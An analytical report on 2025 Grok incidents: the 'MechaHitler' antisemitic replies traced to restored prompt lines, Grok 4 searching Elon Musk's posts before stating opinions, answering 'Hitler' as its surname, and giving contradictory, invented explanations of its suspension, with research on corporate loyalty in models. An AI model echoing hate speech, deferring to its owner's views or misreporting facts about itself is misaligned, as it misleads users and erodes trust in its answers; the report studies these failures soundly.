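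If this reconstruction is right, the surname remark was the main cause of the replies that followed. Grok's post-training should have prevented that remark, when the user only wanted a name. When somebody later asked about historical figures, Grok had to contradict two of its own posts to give a decent answer.

### Where the name came from

Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* traces the name MechaHitler to *Wolfenstein 3D*, a 1992 video game in which Hitler is a boss in a mechanical suit. Grok could have known the name from pre-training, but it probably did not bring it up first. Judging by Mowshowitz's account, a user had offered Grok a choice between MechaHitler and an insulting name about Jews.

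Mowshowitz quotes Anna Salamon, who spent ten minutes looking through the posts and thought it unfair to say that Grok had proclaimed itself MechaHitler. He agreed that the claim was a stretch, "but only a bit". Grok could have refused or taken the other name. It also went beyond choosing a name and described itself as efficient, unyielding and "engineered for maximum based output".

That last phrase is very close to "maximally based" in the returned instructions. It is the best sign in the reported replies that the old block shaped how Grok described itself, though X users often say "based" and the model may have picked the word up from them. xAI did not include the "maximally based" line among the three it blamed. It may have been looking for lines that produced hate speech, and a boast about being based is not necessarily hate speech.

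Once the name "MechaHitler" had appeared in one reply, users repeated it and Grok kept answering to it. Goedecke notes in *Mecha-Hitler, Grok* that the bot seemed to accept "Grokler" just as readily. The public prompt named the bot Grok but didn't tell it what to do when users tried to rename it, and playing along fit the restored instructions to be engaging. The joke then spread so widely that Grok 4 found it on the web when users asked for its surname.

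### The public lines and the unpublished ones

Before xAI's apology, most commentators blamed two other instructions because those were the ones they could read. In the weekend's change to the public prompt, xAI had told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to hold back "politically incorrect" claims if it had good support for them. Techdirt's *Grok Becomes 'MechaHitler,' Twitter Becomes X* blamed these lines, and Willison also guessed at first that they were the cause.

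xAI's deletion of the second line late on 8 July looked like a confession. Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council, an immigrant advocacy group, noticed it and suggested that the line may have turned Grok into a Nazi, according to Ars Technica's *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing "woke filters"*. But the line soon returned in a stricter form that asks for "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims", as The Decoder reports in *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. xAI would hardly have restored it if the company thought the basic idea had caused the disaster.

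The Verge's *xAI explains the Grok Nazi meltdown* points out that the instructions xAI blamed were separate from the public ones. The two sets are similar enough to be confused. The public line is about claims and requires Grok to have support for them, so it doesn't permit Grok to recommend Hitler, which no evidence could justify. The unpublished line is about people Grok need not worry about offending, and it doesn't require Grok to have support for what it says.

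Still, Grok had changed before the worst replies. It told one user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Asked whether a particular group ran Hollywood, it answered "Jewish executives" and offered theories about why they would want to subvert the culture. TechCrunch places these replies shortly after Musk's announcement of 4 July, and Mowshowitz puts them before the Hitler posts. They probably date from the weekend. If so, the old instructions can't have caused them, because xAI's software didn't restore those instructions until Monday night. The weekend's prompt change or a change to the model could have caused them.

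The instructions xAI removed that weekend may have mattered as much as those it added. Wyatt Walls, the user who had exposed the February line about Musk and Trump, noted that the same change removed instructions to be cautious about X posts and search results. A model without that warning is more likely to accept what a thread contains. xAI then added the old block, which included instructions to reflect the thread's tone. xAI has not said whether its three lines would have had the same effect if added to the prompt from a week earlier.

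### Whether the prompt or the model was at fault

xAI wrote that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", in a post that KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reproduces. As a description of the trigger, this is probably right. xAI altered the bot's software, the worst replies followed within hours, and they stopped in its replays once it had deleted the old instructions. The private Grok app went on behaving normally, according to both the company and the users whom Mowshowitz quotes. If the app was running the same model, the model did not post like this without help.

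But the company's tests can't show that the model was blameless, because the ablations changed only the prompt. They can show that this version of Grok misbehaved only when the prompt included the three lines. A different model, given the same lines and the same thread, might have just identified the account.

The programmer Ian Bicking objected early on, in a comment that appears in Willison's *14 posts tagged "grok"*, that it was credulous to blame a prompt update, because a tweak to the prompt does not push other companies' models into Nazism and fantasies of rape. Even if the prompt did unlock the behaviour, he argued, that itself points to a looser approach to safety at xAI. Mowshowitz was likewise "very confident" that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini would not have behaved this way if given the line about political incorrectness.

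Both men were writing before xAI disclosed the returned instructions, so they had the milder public lines in mind, and neither reported a test. That weakens the first half of Bicking's objection. The second half still holds, because developers train models partly to refuse when a prompt or a user steers them toward something vile. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told Czopek that a single sentence can fundamentally change how these systems respond. He may be right about chatbots in general, but how much one sentence changes Grok's responses still depends on the model xAI trained.

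Musk's explanation also points toward training. He wrote on 9 July that "Grok was too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please. How readily a model goes along with users is largely learned in post-training. His remark is therefore hard to reconcile with the statement his company issued two days later, unless he meant that the prompt had made Grok compliant, which the line about tone could certainly do. He also put too much of the blame on users. Many people did try to provoke Grok, but Engadget reports that some replies contained Nazi references nobody had asked for, and in the Steinberg thread the first slur came in reply to a request for a name.

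Even xAI did not describe the problem consistently. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) reports that on the afternoon of 8 July, xAI said users' feedback let it "update the model where training could be improved". This may just have been a hurried statement. By the end of the week, xAI no longer mentioned training as part of the problem.

Some observers suspected that training played the larger part. Musk had asked for politically incorrect training material less than three weeks earlier, and Walls read his posts as a sign that xAI was fine-tuning Grok. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, wrote that it is very hard to give a trained assistant right-wing views, and that xAI must have "beat this guy up pretty hard". Read thought that new training data and a badly written prompt had probably worked together, though he noted that retraining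 is expensive. No one has produced evidence that the "divisive facts" Musk asked for in June had reached the model by July. The Grok app behaved normally, which would need explaining if it shared a model trained on those facts with the reply bot.

Walls also suggested, according to Read, that the reply bot may already have been running Grok 4. He pointed to a reply in which Grok answered a question about Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and sex offender, in the first person as if it were Musk. Grok 4, it turned out, tended to consult Musk's views. The evidence is thin, since a model told to reply "just like a human" could also have answered as Musk by copying one of his statements. But if Walls was right, the bot and the app were using different models, and the comparison between them no longer helps xAI's case.

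xAI called the three lines "deprecated", so they were presumably once in use, though xAI has not said when. This complicates its account. If the reply bot ran with the lines earlier in 2025 and did not praise Hitler, then something else had changed by July, either in the model or in the rest of the prompt. If it did praise Hitler at the time, perhaps less often, xAI may have had a reason to retire the lines and should have known they were dangerous.

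Better evidence would come from running the same threads under several conditions. xAI could take the model as it stood on 8 July and compare four prompts: one with the weekend's public changes, one with the returned block, one with both and one with neither. It could repeat this with the Grok 3 of early June. If the June model did not endorse Hitler under the full July prompt, xAI must have changed something in training. Outsiders could put the same text into ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and if those models also endorsed Hitler, Bicking would be wrong. Each thread would need many runs to measure how often such replies occur, since a model's answer varies from one attempt to the next.

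Outsiders can only approximate this. They have the eleven returned lines, but not the complete text the model received, the bot's instructions for analysing a post, or a model they can be sure is the July version. The Decoder complained that xAI had disclosed little about Grok's training data or alignment methods. The members of Congress asked in their letter what xAI did to limit antisemitic material in training, and whether its tests before the July update had shown any sign of trouble.

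xAI's statement does describe such tests. The company says it examines each new model alone, then connects it to the reply bot and tries it against the range of personas found on X. But the change on 7 July was an update to the surrounding software, and xAI did not say whether it ran the tests again for that.

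## Why Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's opinions

xAI launched Grok 4 on the evening of 9 July 2025, a little over a day after it had disabled the reply bot. By 10 July users were reporting that the new model sometimes searched for Musk's posts before it gave an opinion. They saw this in private chats that contained only their own question, so there was no hostile thread for Grok to copy. Jeremy Howard, an Australian data scientist, got the same result "on a fresh Grok 4 chat with no custom instructions", as he wrote in a post that TechSpot reproduces.

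### One question, step by step

Willison (2025), in *Grok*, published the most complete record of a run on 11 July. He had heard about the searches from Howard, bought a month's subscription and typed: "Who do you support in the Israel vs Palestine conflict. One word answer only." Grok looked up Musk on the first attempt. The app displayed these steps:

1. Grok noted that the user wanted a one-word answer.
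2. It wrote that "as Grok, I don't have personal opinions", but that it was built to seek truth.
3. It called the topic controversial and suggested that a search might help.
4. It searched the web for "Elon Musk stance on Israel Palestine conflict".
5. It searched X for "from:elonmusk (Israel OR Palestine OR Gaza OR Hamas)".
6. It wrote that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence", and that it was checking whether his views "guide the answer".
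7. It answered "Israel".

The two searches returned 10 web pages and 19 posts. The web search was about Musk, and the X search used "from:" to limit the results to his account, so all 19 posts should be his. Grok didn't search for what Israelis, Palestinians or anyone else thought, although xAI had told it in the system prompt to find sources from all sides of a controversy.

In this trace, Grok gave its reason for consulting Musk only after it had run the searches. The reason it gave was his influence, and his ownership of the company that made Grok does not appear anywhere in the trace.

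Howard had asked nearly the same question. MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) reports that 54 of the 64 citations in his run referred to Musk's views. That figure describes the sources behind a single answer. It shows how completely Musk could dominate Grok's research once Grok had started looking for him, but it doesn't measure how often Grok looked, although people sometimes quote it as a frequency.

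The technology site TechCrunch then asked Grok for its stance on US immigration and on abortion. Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* reports that the trace again included "searching for Elon Musk views". The immigration answer also had a section on Grok's "alignment with xAI Founder's views", which described Musk as an advocate of "reformed, selective legal immigration". Users could see this section without opening the trace.

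The same happened when a reporter asked whom Grok supported for mayor of New York. In CNBC's *Grok 4 appears to seek Elon Musk’s views when answering controversial questions* (2025), Grok suggests the Republican Curtis Sliwa because his focus on crime "aligns with concerns frequently raised by Elon Musk". Grok inferred this choice from Musk's general concerns rather than reporting an endorsement.

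### How the wording changed the result

An X user, @wasted_alpha, noticed that replacing "who do you" with "who should one" could produce a very different result. When Willison tried it, Grok ignored the instruction to answer in one word, ran three web searches and two searches of X, and wrote a long answer with a table of arguments for each side. Willison reports no search for Musk this time.

A user who asks Grok "Who do you support" wants Grok's own opinion. Changing the wording slightly to "Who should one support" makes it a question about the conflict, which Grok can answer by collecting arguments as it would for any other research question.

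In the table from that second run, though, Grok added a column called "Balanced/Substantiated Reality" beside the arguments for each side, and this column favoured Israel in all four rows. Grok might therefore have answered "Israel" to the original question without reading Musk's posts. To find out whether his posts changed the answer, somebody would have to run the same question many times with them missing from the search results, and nobody has published such a test.

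Neutral subjects did not set off the search. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) notes that Grok consulted no posts by Musk when a user asked for the best type of mango. That question also calls for a preference Grok doesn't have, so a lack of opinion was evidently not enough to set off the search. The question had to be one on which people take sides, too, or perhaps just one on which Musk was likely to have posted.

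Grok did not always search for Musk's views on contentious questions. CNBC asked it many others without seeing such a search, and found that results varied with the phrasing.

The most informative exception came from @wasted_alpha, who repeated Willison's request for a one-word answer. Grok again wrote that it had no personal opinions. It then searched X for posts by its own account, @grok, found none on the subject, and searched the web for "Grok AI stance on Israel Palestine conflict". The results included pages from Al Jazeera, NPR and CNN. Grok answered "Palestine" and added a flag.

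Both runs went wrong at the same point. After noting that it had no opinion, Grok searched for one that somebody had already stated, and it looked only at sources connected with itself. It searched for its own name in one run and for its owner in the other, and reached opposite answers. If Grok had already held Musk's views, it would not have needed to search, and it would have been very unlikely to side with Palestine after looking itself up.

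### From its maker to an opinion

Willison's explanation was that Grok knows it is "Grok 4 built by xAI" and knows that Musk owns xAI, so when a user wants its opinion it often decides to find out what Musk thinks. Written out in Grok's terms, the inference looks like this:

1. The user is asking for my opinion.
2. I have no opinions of my own.
3. I am Grok 4, and xAI built me.
4. Elon Musk owns xAI.
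5. So his opinion can stand in for mine.

The user asked for Grok's opinion, and Grok wrote in its trace, in almost those words, that it didn't have one. Its identity comes from the system prompt, which opens with "You are Grok 4 built by xAI." The prompt doesn't mention who owns xAI, but the model would have learned that from public internet text in its training data.

None of this justifies looking up Musk's opinion, because knowing who owns its developer doesn't give Grok an opinion about a war. The user had allowed only a one-word answer, which left Grok little room to decline to choose or explain that it takes no side. Willison called the prompt "an obvious gotcha question", and it did push Grok toward finding an answer somewhere.

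Talia Ringer, a computer specialist at the University of Illinois, explained the last step differently in an Associated Press story, which The Journal ran as *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*. Ringer thought Grok was misreading "Who do you support?" as a question about whom xAI's leadership supports. People often use "you" this way, as when a customer asks a shop assistant "Do you sell batteries?" and means the shop. On this reading, Grok was reporting the company's position and had no view about what its own should be.

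Tim Kellogg, an AI architect at the software company Icertis, thought Grok had somehow come to believe that "its own values must align with Musk's own values". The immigration answer fits this explanation better, because Grok would have had no reason to write a section on how well it aligned with its founder if it had taken the question to be about him. One of the traces in Engadget's report also includes the line "As Grok, built by xAI, alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered", which connects who built Grok to whose opinion it considers. Willison's trace doesn't include that step. Both readings could still be right for different runs.

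xAI gave its own explanation on 15 July, in the same statement where it explained the surname searches. It wrote that when a user asks "What do you think?", the model reasons that as an AI it has no opinion but, knowing it is xAI's Grok 4, searches for what xAI or Musk has said "to align itself with the company".

xAI's explanation is very close to what Willison had guessed four days earlier. Its agreement with him is some evidence that he was right, because xAI could see things he could not, including the whole prompt and the model's complete reasoning. That evidence would be stronger if the company had published any of this material or said how many conversations it had examined. The explanation suits xAI because it makes the searches unintended, but it is also unflattering, because a company that advertised a "maximally truth-seeking" AI was admitting that its model looked for the company's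 position.

### What a single line about identity can do

The inference holds only if a sentence as plain as "You are Grok 4 built by xAI" can make a model favor its owner. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) tested something similar on other companies' models in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*. They gave a model a list of good and bad words and told it to write one of two names beside each word. Writing "OpenAI" beside "wonderful" and "Google" beside "terrible" would show a preference for OpenAI.

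Through the API, with no system prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4o showed no significant preference for its own name over its competitors'. The researchers found signs that it could not identify itself; when they asked which version of Claude it was, it answered Claude 2.0. When they added a line to the system prompt saying that it was ChatGPT, it favoured OpenAI over Google in 98 percent of its answers. That fell to 10 percent when the line said it was the competing model, so the preference followed the identity in the prompt even when that identity was false.

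The effect also appeared with chief executives, but it was weaker. GPT-4o favoured OpenAI's Sam Altman over Anthropic's Dario Amodei in 80 percent of its answers when it was told it was ChatGPT, and in 67 percent when it was told it was the competitor. It favoured Altman over Google's Sundar Pichai in 38 and 9 percent of answers respectively. Both models tested rated Pichai highly whichever identity they were given, so a chief executive's reputation mattered as well as his connection to the model.

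Lehr and colleagues did not test Grok, and choosing names for a word list is very different from searching X for somebody's political views. But their experiment shows that the factors Willison described are enough to change a model's preferences in some cases, without any instruction to favour the owner. A similar test for Grok 4 would remove "built by xAI", or name a different maker, and check whether Grok searched for a different owner's views.

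A model's connection to its maker doesn't always bias it in the maker's favour. *Value Leakage* (2026) describes an experiment in which several models read a post that tagged an AI company and then estimated the chance that language models would lead to artificial general intelligence by 2035. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 gave an estimate about 3.2 percent higher when the post tagged Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did not change its estimate when the post tagged OpenAI, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave an estimate about 3.9 percent lower when it tagged Google. So not every model takes the last step of Grok's inference.

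### Whether xAI had told Grok to do it

Many people suspected a hidden instruction, which was reasonable after February's line about Musk and Trump. Willison asked Grok 4 for its system prompt, which it readily recited, and posted the text on GitHub under his user name, simonw (2025). The prompt does not mention Musk. Its instruction on controversial subjects is to "search for a distribution of sources that represents all parties/stakeholders" and to assume that subjective views from the media are biased. The prompt also permits "politically incorrect" claims if Grok can substantiate them, which surprised Willison because xAI had just deleted that permission from the reply bot's prompt.

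A commenter on GitHub pointed out that the text lacked the instructions for Grok's tools. Willison had asked for the search tool's instructions separately, and they didn't mention Musk either. Grok may still have had instructions that it did not recite. That same week, xAI had run the reply bot on lines that were missing from its published prompts.

The traces give a better reason to doubt that Grok had a hidden instruction to consult Musk. In the run that ended in "Palestine", Grok wrote that "guidelines suggest searching for diverse sources", a fair paraphrase of a real line in its prompt, so it could mention a guideline when one was relevant. In the reported traces that led to Musk, it wrote about his influence or about who had built it, but never about a guideline to consult him. A standing order to follow Musk would also be hard to reconcile with the many controversial answers CNBC got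 that did not involve him.

xAI's response also suggests that the behaviour came from the model, not from an instruction in the prompt. On 13 July, The Decoder found a comment in the updated prompt in which a developer wrote that basing Grok's preferences on its developers' public statements was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". If xAI had written an instruction to consult Musk, it could have deleted that instruction. Instead, it added lines against the practice and promised to work on the model.

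Another possible explanation is that Grok misread the word "stakeholders" in its prompt. The word presumably meant people with a stake in the controversy, but Musk is the most prominent stakeholder in xAI. This explanation fits poorly with Willison's trace, because a model trying to represent all stakeholders would not look up just one. xAI's edits to the prompt don't settle the question. *Don't Change My View* (2025), a study of ideological bias, prints a Grok 4 prompt that still has "parties/stakeholders" but also has a rule, absent from Willison's copy, to reject vulgar earlier posts by Grok. A copy from 13 July has only "all parties".

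### Trained agreement or a habit of searching

Training might have rewarded Grok for agreeing with Musk. Employees or graders who knew of his complaints about Grok's politics could have favoured answers he would like. Kellogg described the behaviour as "baked into the core of Grok", which is consistent with this explanation, but he also said it wasn't clear to him how it had happened.

If xAI had trained Grok to hold Musk's opinions, however, the searches would be hard to explain, because a model that has learned somebody's position on immigration can state it without looking it up. The searches make more sense if Grok had learned at most a general readiness to defer to Musk. Promptfoo, a company that makes software for testing AI models, also found no sign of general loyalty to Musk when it compared Grok with three other models. Its *Evaluating political bias in LLMs* reports that Grok was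 harsher on Musk's companies than the other three were, and that it was one of the two models closest to the political centre.

Research on later versions of Grok suggests the opposite. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) gave 21 models from seven companies 206 unfavourable news stories about those companies and asked for their views in 25 ways. They measured how much more favourably each company's models discussed its own scandals than expected, given how those models treated other companies and how other models treated the same stories. On a scale from 0 (no favouritism) to 1 (the most possible), xAI's models scored highest at 0.15, followed by DeepSeek's at 0.08, Anthropic's at 0.05 and OpenAI's at 0.04. The models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no significant favouritism.

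One of the stories was a blog post about Grok looking up Musk's opinions before it answered on Israel and Gaza. When the researchers asked Grok 4.3 how the story should change their behaviour toward xAI, it replied "No changes needed" and called the episode "a transient reasoning quirk" that xAI had detected and fixed. The researchers chose this example because it was unusually favourable, so it isn't typical of Grok 4.3.

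Finke and Casper consider three reasons a model might be loyal to the company that made it. The company might have made it loyal on purpose, or by accident, for instance by training it on employees' writing. Or the model might have developed the goal itself, to protect its own position. They can't tell from their data which of these happened. Their findings also may not explain why Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions, because the xAI models they tested all came out after Grok 4, and protecting a company's reputation is different from adopting its owner's opinion on a war.

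*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared answers about abortion from Grok 3, collected in February 2026, with answers from Grok 4.3, collected in July 2026. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8 percent of its early answers. Grok 4.3 took one more often, and did so in reply to the first question for 34 percent of strongly liberal users. The content of the answers also changed in a direction that matched Musk's public statements. The author cautions that the data show a change between releases but not the reason for it. Neither this result nor Grok's praise of Musk in November 2025 establishes what xAI had trained into the model by July 2025.

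There is better evidence that training taught Grok 4 to search. xAI says in its launch announcement, *Grok 4* (2025), that it used reinforcement learning to teach the model to use tools, choose its own search queries and find information "from deep within X". In the demonstration, a user half remembers a popular post about a word puzzle involving legs. Grok searches repeatedly, narrowing the results by date and number of likes, until it finds a likely match. xAI also instructed Grok in the system prompt not to shy away from "deeper and wider searches" based on the activity of "specific users/entities".

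That method works well for a lost post, because there is a fact to find. If the model has no opinion, searching can't answer "Who do you support?", but a model that has learned to treat hard questions as research problems may search anyway. The closest thing to an answer it can find is a statement by someone connected with Grok.

The habit explains why Grok searched, but not why it picked Musk. He has a very large following on X, so he might turn up in searches on many subjects for that reason alone. AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* describes a possible example. Grok was asked "Should we colonize Mars?", which doesn't ask for its own view, and it still began with Musk's latest posts. But Musk runs a rocket company and has campaigned for a Mars colony for years, so almost any researcher would consult him. He has no comparable expertise on Gaza or abortion, so Grok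 more likely picked him on those subjects because of his link to xAI. The search habit and Willison's inference probably worked together there.

### How far the traces can be trusted

The traces are the main evidence for the inference, but they were probably summaries. Willison (2025) observed in *Grok 4*, his first notes on the model, that users could not see its reasoning tokens, the full text it generates while working out an answer. A step that seems missing from a trace, such as the fact that Musk owns xAI, may have been in the hidden text.

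Here too, the searches are better evidence than the reasons Grok gave for them. Users could open the lists of results and see Musk's posts, and several people obtained such lists independently. Grok gave different reasons for the same search, citing Musk's influence in Willison's run and alignment with him in another.

Varying the question avoids part of this problem because it doesn't require believing Grok's account of itself. If changing "do you" to "should one" reliably stops the searches for Musk, then the request for Grok's own opinion is a cause of them, whatever the trace contains. Showing that the effect is reliable would take many runs of each version, and the published comparison used only a handful.

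### How often it happened

Willison knew of four runs of the one-word question. In three, Grok looked up Musk's opinions, and in the fourth it looked up its own past statements. These runs weren't a random sample, since a run in which Grok consulted nobody would have attracted little attention. Even in a random sample, three out of four would be consistent with Grok consulting Musk's opinions anywhere from about 20 to 99 percent of the time.

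Journalists and users added perhaps a dozen more runs on other subjects. SFist (2025) describes one in which Grok turned to Musk's comments when asked which side it supported in the Ukraine war. Edwards (2025), in *New Grok AI model surprises experts by checking Elon Musk's views*, wrote that the output reportedly varied between prompts and between users. CNBC did not say how many controversial questions produced no search.

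Nobody seems to have measured how often Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions. The studies from 2026 measured how Grok discusses its maker or answers on abortion. Measuring the search rate now would be difficult, because a researcher would need the model as it was in the second week of July 2025, with that week's prompt and search tools, and developers withdraw old models. By the time the audit of Grok's abortion answers appeared, its author could no longer query Grok 3.

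## Answers about itself that Grok took from other people's text

Grok 4 also searched for its own name in the week that it was searching for Musk's opinions. On 13 July 2025, Riley Goodside, an engineer known for his experiments with prompts, asked Grok 4 Heavy to "return your surname and no other text", and it answered "Hitler". Tech Issues Today (2025) reports that he got this answer in five consecutive chats and posted a screen recording of them.

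### A surname from the search results

In its statement of 15 July, which Willison (2025) copied onto his blog, xAI said that Grok 4's searches for a surname had "picked up a viral meme where it called itself 'MechaHitler'". The meme came from the reply bot's posts of 8 July. The name seems to have travelled like this:

1. A user offers the reply bot the name MechaHitler, and the bot accepts it.
2. Other users share screenshots, and news outlets put the name in their headlines.
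3. Somebody asks Grok 4 for its surname. Nothing in its instructions supplies one, so it searches.
4. The results describe Grok calling itself MechaHitler. Grok drops the "Mecha" and answers "Hitler".
5. Users post that answer on X, where the next search can find it.

There is some evidence for the last step. One user posted Grok's notes from a later run, which included the line "Recent X posts show Grok 4 Heavy replying 'Hitler' when asked for its surname". By then Grok could find its own earlier answer in other people's posts and repeat it, even without the meme.

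Grok 4 treated reports of the Grok reply bot's posts of 8 July as information about what it was called. A report of how a person introduced himself is usually good evidence of his name, because he would know it. The posts were not evidence of this kind, because the bot had gone along with a name from a stranger. It later called its use of the name "pure satire", as Michigan Public reported.

How often this happened is unclear. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says Grok 4 "consistently" answered "Hitler". But Tech Issues Today found users who got "smith", "4" or "none", and others who got "Hitler" from the ordinary Grok 4. "None" was the right answer, so Grok could answer correctly even when the user allowed no other text. The site also found screenshots of other companies' chatbots, and of an earlier Grok, answering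 "Hitler". Those models may have searched too, or users may have steered them toward that answer earlier in the chat.

Simon Smith, an X user, linked the answers to "hyperstition", the idea that a fiction can become true by circulating. Emad Mostaque, who founded the image-generation company Stability AI, suggested that developers should perhaps give their models an explicit sense of self "to ground them".

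### The slower route through training

Grok 4 is very unlikely to have learned the name MechaHitler in training, since xAI launched it about a day after the reply bot's posts. A later model could learn it, because the public internet now contains a lot of text connecting Grok with the name, and could then give it without searching.

That loop would take months, compared with days for the search loop, and it would be harder to break. A developer can tell a model not to search for its own name, but the instruction does not remove what the model has already learned. But most of the coverage treats the episode as a scandal, so a model trained on it might learn that Grok once called itself MechaHitler, which is true, and never answer to the name. xAI could also filter the coverage out of the training data. There is no public evidence that a later Grok has learned the surname this way, but something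 similar had already happened to the first Grok.

### OpenAI's policy in Grok's answer

In December 2023, within days of Grok's wide release, the security tester Jax Winterbourne posted a screenshot of Grok refusing a request because "it goes against OpenAI's use case policy". *Elon Musk’s new AI bot, Grok, causes stir* (2023) notes that OpenAI makes ChatGPT, the product Grok was supposed to compete with. According to The Hindu, some users wondered whether xAI had built Grok on OpenAI's code.

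Igor Babuschkin of xAI accepted that the answer was real. "The web is full of ChatGPT outputs", he wrote, and xAI had accidentally picked some up when it trained Grok on a large amount of web data. He also said in the post, which the Daily Dot reproduces, that the problem was very rare, that future versions would not have it, and that xAI had used no OpenAI code.

The mechanism he described is plausible. People had been pasting ChatGPT's answers into websites for a year, including refusals that mention OpenAI's policies. A model that learns to predict this text learns these refusals as stock phrases that include the company's name. When a request calls for a refusal, such a phrase is a likely continuation, and nothing in it marks "OpenAI" as the part to replace.

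Willison doubted that web data alone was responsible. He suspected that xAI had fine-tuned Grok on answers written by OpenAI's models. Users would see the same result either way, but fine-tuning would be more embarrassing for xAI because developers choose that data deliberately. Even so, the company might not have known where a borrowed dataset came from.

More than two years later, on 30 April 2026, Musk admitted during the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI that xAI had "distilled" OpenAI's models to some extent, as Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) reports. In distillation, a developer trains one model on text generated by a stronger one. TechRound, citing The New York Times, says Musk testified that AI companies generally distill one another and that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's technology to train its own models. He later told the court that it was "standard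 practice to use other AIs to validate your AI", which could just mean checking a model's answers.

The testimony makes Willison's suspicion more believable, but the reports leave unclear which version of Grok Musk meant and when xAI did the distillation. The testimony is consistent with Babuschkin's denial of using OpenAI's code, because a company can distill a model without seeing its code.

### How often models name the wrong maker

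In Winterbourne's screenshot, Grok claimed to be bound by another company's rules, but it did not claim to be ChatGPT. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024), an early study of such errors, would class this as a mistaken relationship. The study's other categories are giving the wrong name, pointing users to another model's documentation or tools, and claiming another model's abilities.

*Just Ask* (2026) gives the clearest recent count, in which 11 of 41 models (27 percent) claimed at some point that a different organisation had developed them. Some made more than one false claim.

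| Developer falsely claimed | Models | Who really made them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5 | AllenAI, Arcee, ByteDance, Morph, StepFun |
| DeepSeek | 4 | Arcee, Prime Intellect, StepFun, TNG |
| Anthropic | 4 | AllenAI, ByteDance, Mistral, Prime Intellect |
| Others | 2 | Baidu, ByteDance |

No xAI model is on the list. Some of the errors may be partly right, because small developers often build on a larger company's open model. TNG, for instance, is known for merging DeepSeek's models into new ones. Baidu's ERNIE named a developer called "OpenCore AI", which is harder to explain.

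*STEMMA* (2026), which uses adversarial prompts to test whether models keep to their identity, found a similar pattern. When models named the wrong maker, it was mostly Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The web contains a lot of text from these companies' chatbots, and other developers have reason to distill their models, so the pattern fits both Babuschkin's explanation and Willison's.

A model can apparently learn the right answer to "Who are you?" without being able to recognise its own writing. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked models that question, and every model except the Chinese model GLM named its own family correctly every time. The same study had models guess which model had written a piece of text. Between 94 and 97.7 percent of the guesses went to GPT or Claude, and Grok almost never named itself.

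Reasoning before answering also seems to help models identify themselves correctly. After GPT-4o accepted the suggestion that it was a version of Claude, Lehr and colleagues tried the same questions on four reasoning models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In 320 trials, the models named the wrong family four times and refused to answer twice. In the rest, they corrected the researchers and named the right family, though not the exact model.

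### Grok's reasons for its suspension

On 11 August 2025 X suspended the @grok account for less than half an hour. X gave no official reason, according to the AFP story *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims*, so users asked Grok why it had been suspended.

Grok gave several incompatible answers about its suspension from X. In one, it said X had suspended it for stating that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza. In others, it blamed a technical bug, X's policy on hateful conduct, or users who had reported wrong answers. Gizmodo (2025) also quotes Grok denying the suspension, calling itself "fully operational and unsuspended" and blaming the story on misinformation. NDTV's *Elon Musk's Grok Account Briefly Suspended On X?* reports another answer, in which Grok wrote that the screenshot of its suspension was fake and stemmed from "a July 2025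 glitch", when an update error had made it post offensive content.

Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error", but never said what the error was. He added that "Grok doesn't actually know why it was suspended", which was almost certainly right, because X suspends accounts through its own systems and the model has no access to them. The Gaza explanation could still be true, but Grok's repeating it isn't further evidence for it.

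Several of the answers seem to apply news from July to a later event. Grok told one user that xAI had removed inappropriate posts and added safeguards against hate speech, which is nearly what its account had announced on 8 July. It told an AFP reporter that a July update had loosened its filters to make it "more engaging" and less "politically correct". Both phrases echo the prompt lines that xAI had blamed in its July apology. A search for why Grok was in trouble would have found many pages about July and very few about an event only hours old.

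Grok also told AFP that "Musk and xAI are censoring me". People on X had been making that accusation for months, and it suited the defiant character Grok was playing that day. Its account had returned announcing that it was "more based than ever". Earlier, when the AI expert David Caswell asked who might have modified its system prompt in May, Grok named Musk as the "most likely" culprit. It had no better information for that guess than anyone who followed the news.

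### A life story for a therapist

A question can also prompt a much longer story. In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025) treated ChatGPT, Gemini and two modes of Grok 4 as psychotherapy clients for up to four weeks. In the first stage, they told each model that it was the client and they were the therapist, and asked it questions written for human clients about its early years, relationships, failures and fears. They reassured it with lines such as "You can fully trust me as your therapist", but did not suggest that its training had been painful. In the second stage, they gave it standard questionnaires on anxiety, shame, personality and other traits.

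Grok answered with a biography in which its "early years" were "a blur of rapid evolution" and it then emerged from xAI's labs with a directive to be helpful, truthful and "a bit irreverent". It presented fine-tuning as the turning point of its life. It described wanting to explore and "hitting those invisible walls", and said the experience had left it hesitant. It repeated these themes in dozens of answers, including answers to questions unrelated to training. Claude, Anthropic's model, refused to play the client.

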